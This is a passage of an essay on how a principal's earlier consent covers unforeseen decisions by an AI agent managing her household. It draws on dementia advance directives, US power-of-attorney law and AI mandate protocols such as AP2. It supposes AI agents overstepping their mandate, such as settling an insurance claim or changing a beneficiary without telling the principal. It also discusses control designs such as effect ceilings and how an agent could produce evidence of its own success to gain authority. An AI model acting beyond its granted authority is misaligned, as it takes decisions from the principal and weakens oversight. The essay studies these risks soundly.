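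The regional review committee thought the directive might ask for euthanasia either on admission to a nursing home or earlier, at a time Mrs. Cornel chose. It held that a doctor in such doubt should not go ahead. A medical disciplinary court also found the directive ambiguous and gave Arends a warning. The criminal court acquitted Arends in 2019 because it read the directive together with Mrs. Cornel's repeated conversations with her doctors, husband and daughter.

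The Dutch Supreme Court (2020) upheld that approach, ruling that a doctor must interpret a directive by its wording and by other circumstances that reveal what the patient intended. The patient must still have specifically requested euthanasia for a time when advanced dementia prevents her from expressing her will, and she must be suffering unbearably with no prospect of improvement. Even then, her later words or behavior can rule euthanasia out if they show that her condition is not the one she described. The court accepted that a doctor may give medication before euthanasia if the patient might react unpredictably.

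Under Dutch law, the earlier choice is therefore necessary but not sufficient. Asscher and van de Vathorst explain that the patient's past and present interests must both favour euthanasia, so a doctor could not lawfully end the life of a contented patient. They think that morally the directive should prevail even then. Doctors seldom act on such directives. *No (true) right to die* (2024) reports that six patients with advanced dementia received euthanasia on the basis of a directive in 2022, compared with 282 patients with dementia who were still competent to ask for it. *Euthanasia in advanced dementia* (2026) examined fourteen cases and found that doctors tried to reconcile the patient's written wishes with what she now expressed and how much she appeared to suffer.

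Whether Mrs. Cornel objected depends on what counts as an objection. Wijsbek and Nys say that she did not understand what euthanasia was, so neither her remarks about wanting to die nor her refusals could settle the matter. On Shiffrin's view, her saying that it would be going too far might have been reason enough to stop. Miller and colleagues were also troubled that one doctor could decide what served the patient's autonomy and interests, and whether deceiving the patient was justified. An AI agent that interprets its own mandate is in a position similar to the doctor's, usually with less evidence of what its principal wants. Mrs. Cornel had confirmed her wishes to her family doctor over several years, while a principal may have given an instruction such as "keep costs down" only once.

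### What carries over to a healthy principal

The arguments from identity barely apply to a healthy user. A woman may change her politics, her job and her marriage during a two-year mandate, but she keeps nearly all her memories and most of her character. Few people would say that she became a different person between signing the mandate in January and receiving the bank statement in October. Parfit's Russian might be an exception, but only after several decades.

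Jaworska wrote about people who, unlike a healthy principal, have lost the ability to act on their values. Her division of labor still resembles a standing mandate, in which the principal supplies the values and the AI agent works out the steps. But Jaworska's helper serves the values the person holds now, while an AI agent that relies only on earlier instructions may serve values the principal has since given up.

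Dresser's reasons for giving less weight to choices about the future also apply to competent people. A principal's interests can change in a year, and when she signs the mandate she doesn't know the facts of a later decision or what facing it will be like. But Dresser's remedy is to have others assess a patient's present interests because the patient can't decide for herself, and a competent principal can. If an AI agent overrode her instructions because it had calculated that her interests had changed, it would be treating her as incompetent. Respecting the present person, when she can choose, means doing what she now says.

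A current objection therefore overrides earlier consent. Dworkin and his critics agree on this when the principal is lucid, but disagree once she loses capacity. On Shiffrin's argument, an objection can count even if the person cannot explain it or connect it to her values. Dworkin would count it as evidence of what is good for her, but not as an exercise of autonomy.

Stopping a payment when someone objects also has different effects from stopping an injection, which a nurse can usually give an hour later. A confused woman might tell an AI agent to stop paying the bank that holds her mortgage because she no longer recognizes its name. If the agent obeys for long enough, she could lose the house. Her objection is a good reason to hold the payment until someone has talked to her, as long as that happens before the payment is due. It doesn't authorize the agent to do something else instead,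 such as hiring a cheaper home-care company when she refuses to pay the current one.

### When she does not know

A principal may fail to object because she does not know that a decision is pending. Dworkin remarks that someone who objects to a treatment still objects while asleep, in a "dispositional sense". Similarly, if the woman in the running example means to fight her insurer, she already objects to settling, even though she has never heard of the offer. An AI agent that treats her silence as approval is wrong about what she wants at that moment.

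On many unforeseen questions, the person who gave the mandate will have no view, so the AI agent will have no present wish of hers to follow or violate. Her earlier consent may still stand because nothing has overridden it, but only if it covered the decision in the first place, and her silence can't show that it did.

The legal scholar Alexander Boni-Saenz argues in *Sexual Advance Directives* (2016) that people who expect to lose capacity should be able to consent in advance to sex in long-term care, as long as the later person also agrees. This "consensus of consents" avoids choosing between the earlier and the present person, because it requires both to consent. The later person must express agreement in words or conduct. Silence is not enough, since it may result from her impairment. Canada's Supreme Court took a stricter position in *R. v. J.A.* (2011), ruling that a person cannot consent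 in advance to sexual activity that takes place while she is unconscious.

The Canadian rule would not suit electricity bills, because a mistaken payment is often just a nuisance, while sex involves a person's body and a mistake about consent to it is a grave wrong. But Boni-Saenz's reason for discounting silence applies beyond sex. Silence shows agreement only if agreement is its likely cause, and a principal who has heard nothing would be silent whether or not they agreed.

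The Dutch criminal court accepted that Arends did not ask Mrs. Cornel to confirm her request, because she could not have understood the question. The disciplinary court thought Arends should have tried to tell her anyway. A healthy principal can understand an offer from an insurer, so an AI agent cannot use incapacity as a reason to keep it from her. If her objection would override her earlier consent, she needs to hear about the decision while objecting can still change the outcome. She need not approve everything. The agent could write that it will renew the broadband contract on Friday unless she objects. If she reads the message and does nothing, her silence is some evidence that she agrees, but a message left unread among forty others does not inform her.

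### The three decisions

The insurer's settlement is the clearest case for telling her. Suppose the claim is for water damage, and last week she noticed a damp patch spreading across another ceiling. She now has a good reason to refuse, but the AI agent couldn't learn of it from her email or bank accounts. If it accepts the offer and she objects the next day, she is too late, because the insurer already has its release. Even if her old consent covered settlements, accepting without telling her would deprive her of the chance to withdraw it.

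On this view, unlike Dworkin's, the life insurance beneficiary should be whoever she wants to benefit now, so her earlier choice of her husband gives his name no special protection. The AI agent can't tell from the divorce whom she now wants to benefit, so it has to ask her. Leaving the form alone in the meantime carries some risk, because she could die before replying and her former husband would collect. Changing it on a guess could cut him out when she still wanted him to have the money. Once she dies, there is no present person whose wishes could replace what is on the form. Dresser allows that the rules for property wills might justifiably differ from those for treatment directives, since a will does not settle whether its author lives or dies.

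After the stroke, the four arguments can lead to different conclusions about the woman's instruction to pay her disabled brother's rent from her savings whatever happens to her. Dworkin's argument supports continuing to pay. Dresser would ask how the payments affect her life now, and if the money would otherwise buy home care, that is a strong reason to stop. On Jaworska's view, much depends on whether she still cares about her brother. If she does, the payments serve a value she holds today, even if she can no longer follow her accounts. Under Shiffrin's argument, her distress at each payment would carry weight. The argument from identity would matter only if the stroke had left almost nothing of her memory and character, which few strokes do.

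An AI agent with access to her accounts could not answer most of these questions. Dresser's standard requires someone to watch the patient closely, and Jaworska's requires someone to find out what the patient still cares about. If she forgot how to work the thermostat and was sitting in the cold, the agent might see that the heating bill had fallen by half and record a saving.

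## The view that a grant of authority covers the unforeseen

Dworkin and his critics disagree about whether a decision should follow the wishes a person had when she signed an advance directive or the wishes she has now. A power of attorney can work without settling that, because the principal picks someone to decide and leaves the decisions to him. A mother who signs one for her son consents to his managing her money. On this view, her consent covers repairing a boiler that breaks next winter, even though she didn't think about it when she signed.

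When a principal signs, she can describe and understand the arrangement, in which a particular person will handle particular affairs on her behalf, even if she cannot describe the unforeseen decisions that person may have to make. This idea resembles the "extension view" of medical proxies, but property law has worked out the terms in much more detail.

Without those terms, a grant of authority would be unlimited under this view. In the United States, the terms come mainly from the Uniform Power of Attorney Act (2006) and its official comments, and from the common law of agency, which fills the gaps in the act. Odom, McDonald and Underwood, in *Financial Powers of Attorney*, counted twenty states that had adopted the act by 2016, and other states had borrowed parts of it.

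### What a general grant includes

The act includes an optional form that lists thirteen subjects, including real property, banks, insurance, taxes, and claims and litigation. The principal initials each subject she wants to give the agent authority over, or a single line for all of them. Each subject covers a long list of statutory powers that many principals presumably never read. A document that grants authority to do everything the principal could do has the same effect as initialing all thirteen subjects.

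Every subject also carries incidental powers. Unless the document limits them, the attorney can make contracts on terms he finds agreeable, settle claims, hire a lawyer or an accountant, and "do any lawful act with respect to the subject". NCCUSL explains in its comments that it intended a general grant to be comprehensive.

Some of these provisions cover things the principal could not have known. The attorney's authority extends to property the principal acquires after signing. If she grants authority over family maintenance, he can support children born later and maintain the family's customary standard of living, including its usual vacations. He can also support anyone she has customarily supported or shown an intention to support. In the running example, the woman's disabled brother would qualify if she had been paying his rent. Her attorney could keep paying it even without authority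 to make gifts, which the act treats separately.

NCCUSL counts this flexibility as an advantage over trusts and guardianships, because an attorney can respond informally as circumstances change. Linda Whitton, a law professor and the act's reporter, or drafter, writes in *Durable Powers as an Alternative to Guardianship* (2007) that a principal who grants too little authority may still need a guardian if she loses capacity, but the more authority she grants, the more an attorney can abuse.

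### The car with the failed transmission

No list of powers covers everything, so courts also have to work out what authority a task implies. They often turn to the Restatements, which are summaries of the common law by the American Law Institute, an organization of judges, lawyers and scholars. Under the *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an attorney has actual authority if, when he acts, he reasonably believes from what the principal has conveyed to him that she wants him to act that way.

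A further rule, quoted in Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), extends this authority to acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives", as the attorney reasonably understands them, and this extension is called implied authority. If a principal asks someone to drive a package across the country, that person can buy gasoline at the principal's expense, even if the principal never mentioned it.

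The Government of Quebec's public guidance gives a less obvious example. An owner gives someone power of attorney to sell her car. The transmission then fails, and the prospective buyer wants it replaced. The attorney may arrange the repair if he feels he can't close the sale without it.

The owner had not mentioned repairs and probably did not expect any. The attorney has authority to pay for one because she asked him to sell the car, and only as far as the sale requires it. If the buyer would take the car as it is for a few hundred dollars less, the attorney can close without the repair, and his authority to order one is doubtful. He certainly could not replace the transmission and then decide to keep the car for her because it had become too good to sell.

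Open Casebook gives a hypothetical example of an act that a grant of authority does not cover. Paul hires Adam to buy some first-edition gaming books. The seller, Paul's enemy from junior high, adds a clause that would send Paul's claims over the old bullying to arbitration. Adam has authority to sign a contract for the books, but not one that gives up Paul's right to a trial over something unrelated. The casebook links this example to a 2018 decision, *Yazedjian v. ARC Santa Catalina*. A lawyer who handled someone's tax and estate planning had signed an arbitration agreement included in a hospital admission form, and the court held that the lawyer had no authority to do so.

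Neither Paul nor the car's owner foresaw what came up. The repair falls within the attorney's authority because it serves the task the owner set, but the arbitration clause has nothing to do with buying books. On this view, an attorney may use unforeseen means, but only for an end the principal has authorized.

This works well when the end is as definite as selling a car. It works less well for "keep costs down", since almost anything that saves money is a means to that. Cancelling the woman's home insurance would cut her costs. A reasonable attorney would infer from the circumstances that she wanted to run her household cheaply, not to go without insurance, and the Restatement's rule relies on such inferences. But the vaguer the objective, the more the attorney has to rely on their own judgment, and the less the principal has decided.

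The rule is also based on what the attorney reasonably believes when he acts, not what the principal wanted when she signed. If the woman tells her attorney in July that she means to fight her insurer, he can't rely on what she signed in January to settle in August. If she tells only her sister, he may still have authority to settle, because his belief about her wishes is reasonable even though it is wrong. In that case, the attorney has more leeway under the law than under the moral arguments about changes of mind.

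### Acts that need express words

Some acts lie outside even the broadest general grant. Under the act, an attorney can do the following only if the document expressly authorizes it:

- create, change or end a trust during the principal's lifetime
- make a gift
- create or change rights of survivorship, which pass jointly owned property to the surviving owner
- create or change a beneficiary designation
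- delegate his authority to someone else
- waive the principal's right to benefit from a joint and survivor annuity
- exercise powers that the principal herself holds as a fiduciary for others

The commissioners also give states the option to add authority over the content of the principal's electronic messages and authority to refuse property on her behalf. The principal has to initial each item separately on the form, below a warning that these acts could significantly reduce her property or change who receives it when she dies.

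NCCUSL gives the risk to the principal's property and estate plan as its reason for the rule. That can't be the whole explanation, because an attorney with general authority over real property can sell or mortgage the principal's house, which puts more at risk than most gifts do. One difference is that a court can judge whether a sale served her well by comparing the price with the market. A gift has no price to compare, so whether it was a good idea depends largely on whether she would have wanted to make it. The same is true of choosing who collects her life insurance.

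Delegation seems to be on the list for another reason. The principal's consent to unforeseen decisions depends on her having chosen who would make them, and an attorney who passes his authority to a stranger takes that choice away from her. By the same reasoning, an AI agent would need the principal's express permission to hand part of its mandate to a second AI agent.

Unless the document provides otherwise, even express authority to make gifts covers only the annual amount per recipient that is excluded from federal gift tax. An attorney who is not the principal's ancestor, spouse or descendant can't use his powers to give himself an interest in her property unless she has separately allowed it.

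Courts can read express grants of authority narrowly. In *Dishman v. Dishman*, a 2015 Kentucky case that Odom and colleagues describe, a husband had authorized his wife to transfer his property to the trustee of any trust he had made or might later make. While he was incapacitated, she created a trust for him on a lawyer's advice and named herself as one of the trustees. The trial judge upheld what she had done, but the appeal court reversed because permission to put property into a trust did not include permission to create one.

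States also differ on how express the wording must be. Odom and colleagues report that Tennessee requires express authorization for changing the beneficiary of a life insurance policy, but accepts the phrase "to transact all insurance business" together with a similar catchall. A principal who signs those words may never have thought about beneficiaries. Missouri does not let a principal delegate the making of her will, however the document is worded.

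### Duties the principal cannot sign away

Once an attorney accepts the appointment, the act imposes three duties that the document cannot remove. He must act in good faith, which the act defines as honesty in fact, and stay within the authority granted. He must also follow the principal's reasonable expectations as far as he actually knows them, and otherwise act in her best interest.

The duty to follow the principal's expectations matters most when a decision is unforeseen. NCCUSL explains that it put expectations ahead of best interest because it prefers substituted judgment. But the duty is narrower than substituted judgment. An attorney who doesn't know what the principal expects has to consider her best interest, and the act doesn't tell him to work out from her character what she would have chosen.

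The principal also does not have to write her expectations down. NCCUSL recommends that she do so if they might look unwise to an outsider, since someone may later challenge the attorney for following them. Whitton observes that lawyers often urge principals to discuss their wishes with their attorneys, but that there is little evidence these conversations often happen. Some people sign a power and never tell the person they have named. Such an attorney has full authority but knows none of the principal's expectations, so he can only act in the principal's best interest.

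Six other duties apply unless the document changes them:

| Duty | What it requires of the attorney |
|---|---|
| Loyalty | Act for the principal's benefit |
| Conflicts of interest | Avoid creating conflicts that impair his impartiality |
| Care | Show the care, competence and diligence usual among attorneys in similar circumstances |
| Records | Keep a record of receipts, payments and transactions |
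| Cooperation | Work with whoever makes the principal's health-care decisions |
| Estate plan | Try to preserve the plan, as far as he knows it and it remains in her best interest |

A principal can waive her attorney's duty of loyalty. NCCUSL allowed this with families in mind, since most attorneys are relatives who own property jointly with the principal or expect to inherit from her. It gives the example of a principal who wants her attorney to invest her money in his own business because she would like his family to do better. Without her clear permission, the investment could look like a breach of that duty.

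The common law is stricter about this kind of permission. According to the American Law Institute, a principal's consent excuses disloyal conduct only if the attorney acted in good faith, dealt fairly with her and disclosed the material facts, unless she already knew them or did not want to know them. The consent must also concern a specific act, or a specified type of act that one could reasonably expect in the ordinary course of the relationship. So general consent can cover decisions that the principal hasn't foreseen, but only if the attorney makes them loyally. If the same rule applied to AI agents, a company could not rely on a clause in its terms permitting "any commercial arrangement". To take commissions from insurers, it would have to specify that type of arrangement and disclose the facts that would reasonably affect the user's judgment.

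The act also limits how far a principal can excuse an attorney from liability in advance. Such a clause has no effect if the attorney acted dishonestly, with an improper motive, or with reckless indifference to the principal's best interest or to the purposes of the power. It also has no effect if the attorney got it into the document by abusing the principal's trust.

To enforce these duties, the principal can ask for an account of what the attorney has done with her money, and he normally has thirty days to provide it. Many people can ask a court to review his conduct, including her spouse, parents, descendants and caregiver, a protective agency, and anyone else who shows sufficient interest in her welfare. If she objects, the court must dismiss the request unless it finds that she lacks the capacity to revoke the power. An attorney who violates the act must restore her property to the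 value it would have had without the violation, and must reimburse any legal costs that she or her estate paid on his behalf.

### If her cousin had held the mandate

Suppose the woman in the running example had signed a document giving her two-year mandate to her cousin instead of an AI agent, with the same instructions. In the eighth month, the insurer offers to settle her claim.

Her cousin probably has authority to accept the offer. If she had used the statutory form and initialed "Claims and Litigation", there would be little doubt, because that subject expressly covers settling claims and signing releases. Initialing "Insurance and Annuities" would probably also be enough, because the power to settle claims comes with every subject. Her wording uses neither phrase, so a court would have to interpret it. She gave him her insurance policies and told him to deal with the companies, and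 a reasonable person would expect that to include negotiating over a claim and sometimes agreeing to a figure. It doesn't matter that she never imagined this claim or this offer.

The cousin still has to decide well. If he knows that she would rather fight than take a low offer, he has to respect that preference as long as it is reasonable. If he doesn't know, he has to consider her best interest with ordinary care. That would surely include finding out whether the damage might get worse before he gives up claims for later losses. He would learn about the new damp patch if he looked at the ceiling or telephoned her. If he accepted the offer because it was the fastest way to bring in money, he might have authority and still breach his duty of care.

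The act lists no general duty to consult the principal before acting, and it requires the attorney to disclose transactions only on request. The common law may add further duties. In Quebec, an attorney has to keep the principal informed if she asks or "as circumstances warrant", and a release that she can never undo would seem to warrant it. The view differs most on this point from the argument that the present person comes first. Under the American act, the cousin might legitimately settle her claim without telling her, as long as he had good reason to think she would want him to.

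In the fourteenth month she divorces, and her former husband is still the beneficiary of her life insurance. The act is much clearer about this case. The cousin cannot change the beneficiary, because her document does not expressly mention beneficiaries. He would lack the authority even if she had initialed all thirteen subjects. He might be certain, and correct, that she wants the change, but he would still have to bring her the form to sign.

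The answer would have been different under the commissioners' 1988 statutory form act, which let an attorney with general authority over insurance name the beneficiary. NCCUSL notes in its comments that the 2006 act reversed this. A principal who initialed the word "insurance" would therefore have authorized different things under the two acts, even if she meant the same thing each time. So the scope of a general grant depends partly on what the principal meant and partly on what lawmakers think people should have to say explicitly.

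That weakens the claim that the signature alone expresses her consent, but the 2006 rule is easy to defend. If the cousin wrongly assumes that he lacks authority, she loses a few minutes signing a form, but if he wrongly assumes that he has it, the mistake may not be discovered until she has died and cannot correct it. Even with express authority, he could not name himself without further permission, and he would still have to follow what he knew of her expectations. If he knew that she had kept her former husband on the policy for the children's sake, he would have to leave the beneficiary unchanged.

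### Abuse within authority

The main objection to this view is that the people whom principals trust sometimes use their authority to rob them. Whitton writes that financial abuse by attorneys is hard to detect because the attorney usually had actual authority to make the exploitative transaction. She imagines a mother who authorizes her son to make gifts, expecting him to continue her custom of giving all her children or grandchildren equal amounts each year. Once she loses capacity, he favors his own branch of the family with gifts that, taken individually, she authorized.

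Odom and colleagues describe an Alabama case, *Cashion v. Hayden* (2013), in which a businessman named Cashion gave a durable power of attorney to his nephew, Hayden. Hayden secretly used trusts, deeds and a sham lawsuit in Nevada to take control of nearly everything his uncle owned. In court, he argued that the power gave him the broadest possible authority, including authority to do this without his uncle's knowledge. The judge rejected that argument, saying that secret activities are "anathema to the most basic concept of a fiduciary". He declared Hayden's acts void and awarded damages. Hayden's argument would be hard to answer if a signature were enough to legitimate whatever an attorney later decides.

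Nobody knows how common such cases are. In 2007 Whitton found no national system that tracked them, so she relied on three surveys of lawyers. In 1995, 68 percent knew of no abuse, and most of the others knew of only one or two instances. In 1996, 62 percent estimated that 1 percent or less of the powers they had prepared or knew about had been misused. In 2002, 53 percent had encountered fewer than five incidents.

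Whitton reads these results as showing that most lawyers think abuse is rare, but the results are weak evidence that abuse is in fact rare. "Fewer than five" could mean four, and many of the other lawyers may have seen more. Lawyers also see few of the powers that people make from forms without advice, and Whitton notes that nobody had studied whether abuse is more common with those powers. Victims often don't report abuse. Estimates of financial abuse more broadly also disagree. Whitton cites a press report that someone close to the victim was responsible in more than two-thirds of cases, while Odom and colleagues attribute about one-third of elder financial abuse to family and friends.

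The commissioners were once much more cautious. Boxx (2001), in *The Durable Power of Attorney's Place in the Family of Fiduciary Relationships*, describes a model act from 1964 that they intended for people with little property. The principal had to sign before a judge, who had to approve the document. The drafters hoped the judge would know her personally. The document had to state her income and the property it affected, and a court clerk had to keep a copy. The power ended if the property's value rose above a limit, which the few states that adopted the act mostly set between $3,000 and $60,000. The commissioners' later acts kept none of these restrictions.

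Some scholars want to bring back a role for the courts. Carolyn Dessin, a law professor, has proposed that attorneys register with a court, file regular accounts once the principal loses capacity, and file a final account after her death. Whitton objects that a court could not check the accounts without a full inventory of the principal's property, which would cost money and expose her finances. Someone would also have to establish when she lost capacity, which could lead to the court proceeding she signed the power to avoid. A dishonest attorney might not register, and nobody would notice if the principal had no close family or friends.

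Private safeguards also have drawbacks. A principal can name two attorneys and require them to agree, but they may deadlock. She can appoint someone to monitor the attorney, although Whitton points out that anyone she trusted enough for that would probably have been her first choice as attorney. Or she can delay the attorney's authority until she loses capacity. Whitton finds this ironic, because the attorney then gains authority only once the principal can no longer supervise its use. If the authority starts at once, she can see how the attorney handles small decisions and replace him if she is unhappy.

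Whitton concludes that lawmakers should not impose drastic controls before they know how common abuse is and whether the controls would reduce it. She favors clear duties, broad access to court review, and express authorization for the riskiest acts, which are the main safeguards in the act she helped draft. This is reasonable for families, since heavy supervision would burden many honest relatives to catch a few thieves. But court review happens after the fact and only if someone notices a problem, and Cashion found out only because employees of his company did.

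### Signature and duty

Loyalty alone doesn't give anyone authority. A neighbor who understands the woman's finances perfectly and wants only to help her still can't settle her insurance claim. In *Dishman*, the wife had taken legal advice but still could not create a trust that her husband had not authorized. The person who signs the document determines who may decide and about what.

A signature alone doesn't make the decisions legitimate either. In *Harris v. Peterson*, a 2012 case in Georgia's Court of Appeals, a man had authorized his sister-in-law to sell real estate for him. She allegedly asked him to sign a deed giving his share of an inherited property to her husband. He refused, and she signed it herself under the power of attorney. The court accepted that the document gave her the legal right to make the transfer, but held that there was at least a real question whether he had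 authorized an act directly against his wishes.

Legitimacy therefore seems to need both the principal's consent and the attorney's duties to her. She can reasonably agree to decisions she hasn't foreseen because the person making them must serve her and answer to her. Without those duties, she would be agreeing to let him do as he likes with her money. Under the Restatement, an attorney must interpret his instructions as a reasonable person in his position would, in light of his fiduciary duty to the principal. An attorney who reads "deal with the companies" in a self-serving way is therefore, in most cases, acting without her permission rather than misusing a permission she gave.

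Whether she is bound by a decision is a separate question from whether she consented to it. An insurer that accepts a notarized power of attorney in good faith, without knowing that the attorney is misusing it, can generally rely on it. Dalley's *A Theory of Agency Law* explains agency law as a way to stop people from escaping the consequences of their choices by acting through others. That is a good reason to protect the insurer, but it doesn't show that the woman consented to the settlement. If her cousin accepted a poor offer just to be done with the matter, she might no longer have a claim against the insurer, but she might have one against him.

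That second claim is part of why it is reasonable for her to sign. When she gives the same mandate to an AI agent, she can specify the same tasks and limits, but whether software can owe her these duties is disputed.

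## The view that consent reaches only stated limits

If nobody is sure that software can owe its user loyalty, one response is to leave it few decisions in which loyalty would matter. On this view, an AI agent's mandate is legitimate only within limits that the user has approved and other people can check. The user consents to any act within those limits, even one she did not foresee. Any act outside them needs a new decision from her, however sensible it seems.

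People can describe an unforeseen decision in advance only in very general terms, but limits partly solve this problem by describing a set of acts. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, which covers a technical standard (AP2) for purchases by AI agents, gives the example of a user who wants two concert tickets as soon as they go on sale, close to the main stage, for no more than $1,000. She doesn't know the day, the row or the price, but she knows what she will get and the most she can spend.

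Agency law also permits unstated acts that the task implies. An attorney appointed to sell a car, for example, may replace its transmission, whereas on the stated-limits view he would have to call the owner first. AP2's design reflects distrust of this kind of inference when a language model makes it, and one of its principles is "Verifiable Intent, Not Inferred Action".

### What the user signs when she is away

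Google announced AP2 in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops authentication standards. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* covers two situations. When the user is present, they see the final basket and approve it. When the user is absent, the AI agent puts together a purchase that fits a set of constraints the user approved beforehand.

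Before she leaves, she signs two documents. The open Checkout Mandate covers what the AI agent may buy, and the open Payment Mandate covers how it may pay. They are open because they do not yet refer to a particular purchase. The agent drafts both and restates her request as it interpreted it. She then reads and signs them on a "trusted surface", a screen that ordinary code controls and no language model can alter. Once the agent finds a suitable purchase, it fills in closed versions and signs them with its own cryptographic key. The open mandates name that key, so a different agent cannot use them.

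The drafting step is important for consent. No ticket seller's software can check "close to the main stage", so somebody has to turn it into a list of acceptable seats. If the AI agent lists seats beside the stage with half the view blocked, the user can catch the mistake on the screen, but if she signs without reading, the protocol will enforce the list as written, including those seats.

AP2's *Checkout Mandate* lets her limit the shops and the items. AP2's *Payment Mandate* lets her limit who receives the money, which card or account it comes from, the size of each payment, the dates, the number of payments and the total. The specification includes a sample mandate for a pair of sneakers and a purchase that satisfies it. The purchase in the last column is an invented variation.

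| Limit | What the user approved | Purchase that passes | Purchase that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | Demo Merchant | Demo Merchant | Demo Merchant |
| Item | One pair of SuperShoe Limited Edition Gold, women's size 9 | The same pair | The same pair |
| Amount | At most $200.00 | $199.00 | $201.00, including $2 for delivery |
| Time | Within one hour of signing | 13 seconds after signing | Ten minutes after signing |

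Most people who wanted the sneakers would pay the extra $2, but the purchase still fails because the checker applies no test of what a reasonable buyer would want. The rules for items are just as strict. If a user asks for one pair of shoes, in red or blue, and one pair of a particular sock, buying the red shoes and the socks passes. Buying both pairs of shoes without the socks fails, and so does buying only the red shoes.

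Several parties check the final purchase. The shop compares the basket with the Checkout Mandate. The credential provider, which might be a digital wallet, compares the payment with the Payment Mandate, as does the card network if there is one. The shop's payment processor then confirms that the payment credential belongs to this purchase. Ordinary code must carry out these checks and treat any constraint it does not recognize as failed. An attorney, by contrast, interprets his own instructions, and a court may review his reading later. AP2's specification lets a single company play several or all of the checking roles, which makes the arrangement weaker than it looks.

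AP2 recommends that an open mandate expire as soon as the AI agent could reasonably have finished the task. That helps with consent as well as security, because a user is unlikely to change her mind about sneakers within an hour. She could more easily change her mind over two years. AP2 does allow repeated payments, so the woman in the running example could authorize up to twelve monthly payments to her electricity company, totaling at most $1,000. If every bill were $90, the twelfth payment would exceed that limit and fail. To run her whole household this way, she would need a separate mandate for each kind of bill, and the result would resemble a set of standing orders at a bank more than a power of attorney.

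### Limits that other people can read

AP2 covers only payments. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar arrangement, called "authenticated delegation", for almost anything an AI agent does online. The user would issue a digital credential listing the agent's permissions and their limits. A website could then verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular person, and that this person has given the agent the permissions it needs.

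Authentication confirms who someone is, while authorization determines what they may do. If a woman gives an AI agent her logins to deal with an insurer, the logins can show the insurer that the agent comes from her, but not what she agreed to let it do.

South and colleagues imagine a doctor's AI agent that logs in to a telemedicine portal with basic credentials. The portal treats the agent as having a doctor's full abilities and gives it all the patient's records, including a specialist's video assessment. The agent can process only text, so it bases its diagnosis on the written records and adds a standard caveat, which the doctor overlooks. With information about this limitation, the portal could have requested human review of the video. The agent stayed within its permission to see the records, but the people relying on it did not know its limits.

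Limits that outsiders can read may also affect whether an act binds the user. Rida (2025), in *When an AI Agent Says ‘I Agree,’ Who’s Consenting?*, argues that under European law an AI agent can bind a user only within the authority the user gave it, unless the other party can rely on apparent authority. The European Union's digital identity wallet could hold an attestation that one party may spend up to €100 on behalf of another. A shop whose software had read that attestation would struggle to argue that it reasonably believed the agent was authorised to spend €150. A private instruction to the agent would not protect the user in the same way, because the shop would not have seen it.

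The user also needs websites to let her AI agent in. *Delegation Rights* is an economic model of who should control that access, and it defines the right to delegate by four conditions:

- The user can revoke the AI agent's authority.
- The AI agent acts as her representative and does not become a new account holder.
- It cannot do anything that she could not do herself.
- The right concerns only how she uses a permission she already has, by hand or through software.

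In the model, a platform that can exclude AI agents at will discourages users and developers from investing in them, while an unconditional right to use them exposes other people to some of the risks. The paper therefore favors certification, under which a platform could not turn away a certified agent merely for being automated but could still exclude one that was unsafe or that nobody could audit.

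The third condition sets only an outer limit. The woman can change her life insurance beneficiary by logging in, so an AI agent that did it for her would be using a permission she has. Whether she consented depends on what she told the agent to do with that permission. A defender of stated limits needs to limit the agent by both the user's permissions and her instructions, since her permissions usually cover many actions she would never delegate.

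### A different AI agent under the same mandate

Stated limits specify what the AI agent may do but not which AI agent may do it. Dementia raises the question of whether consent survives a change in the person who gave it, but over a two-year mandate the agent she trusted may be what changes. The company may replace the model or add new tools, and the agent may pass work to another agent. It may also change without anyone updating it, because it keeps a record of past interactions. After the woman has approved the cheapest quote three times, it might store a rule that she always wants the cheapest and later apply that rule to her home insurance.

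Which model is running hardly matters for the sneakers, because she gets the same pair at about the same price either way. It matters more when the limits leave the agent more to decide. If the agent may choose any home insurance under $900 a year, she is relying on its judgment about exclusions, deductibles and the insurer's reputation.

Her reasons for choosing the AI agent can also disappear. Suppose she picked it because its maker did not sell insurance, and an insurance company then bought the maker. Every premium might still be under $900, but on Davis's account, which treats the reasons for a preference as part of it, she no longer has the preference that led her to let this AI agent choose.

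AP2 only partly addresses this. It ties an open mandate to the AI agent's key, but a company could presumably replace the model and keep the key. This gap is minor if the mandate lasts an hour, but larger if it lasts two years.

### The changes a grant survives

*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) gives a formal account of when authority survives such changes. It treats the AI agent as the model together with its instructions, memory, tools and arrangements for delegating work. A grant of authority sets two boundaries at the start. The "transition envelope" lists the kinds of change the grant can survive. If any other kind of change occurs, the grant is suspended before the AI agent's next significant act. The "effect ceiling" is the set of effects the AI agent can ever bring about under the grant, and only a new grant from the user can replace it.

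Within the ceiling, the AI agent's authority can vary from day to day. The system proposes the authority that the current task seems to need, and the model then applies one rule:

active authority = proposed authority ∩ effect ceiling

The symbol ∩ means intersection, so the active authority contains only what appears in both sets. Suppose the woman's ceiling consists of paying the electricity company, paying the water company and renewing the broadband contract. The AI agent proposes to renew the broadband and accept the insurer's settlement. Only the broadband renewal is in both sets, so that is all the agent may do, however good its case for settling.

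The system can always reduce its own authority. To increase it again below the ceiling, it needs the evidence specified in the grant, such as a record of successful tasks. Good performance never raises the ceiling. Zhang and Zhang fix the ceiling for security, because an AI agent may be able to produce the evidence of its own success. Consent is another reason to fix it. Fourteen months of correctly paid bills show that the AI agent is good at paying bills, but the woman has not agreed to anything new in that time.

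They also criticize schemes in which an AI agent earns more freedom in stages until no limit remains. If the agent can produce the evidence for each promotion, the scheme guarantees no more than its final stage does. A user who joins such a scheme consents on the first day to the final stage, though she may have thought only about the first.

The two boundaries work independently. Switching to another company's model may suspend the grant even if every effect stays below the ceiling, because the user approved a different AI agent. The task can also change while the AI agent stays the same. Zhang and Zhang's example is a programming AI agent that moves from editing and testing code to publishing it. A household AI agent that goes from negotiating a settlement to signing one makes a similar change.

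They list six overlapping kinds of change that may make a grant out of date. The household examples here are additions.

| Kind of change | Household example | Typical response |
|---|---|---|
| How the AI agent decides | The company installs a new model | Reassess it, and continue only if the grant allows this kind of change |
| What it can do | It gains a tool for signing contracts | Work out its authority again, and reduce it or ask for a new grant |
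| Who does the work | It hires a second AI agent to find a plumber | Give the second one less authority, for that job only |
| Stage of the task | It goes from comparing policies to buying one | Require a separate permission for the new stage |
| What it relies on | It stores advice from an insurer's email as a rule | Record where the rule came from, and review it before any major act |
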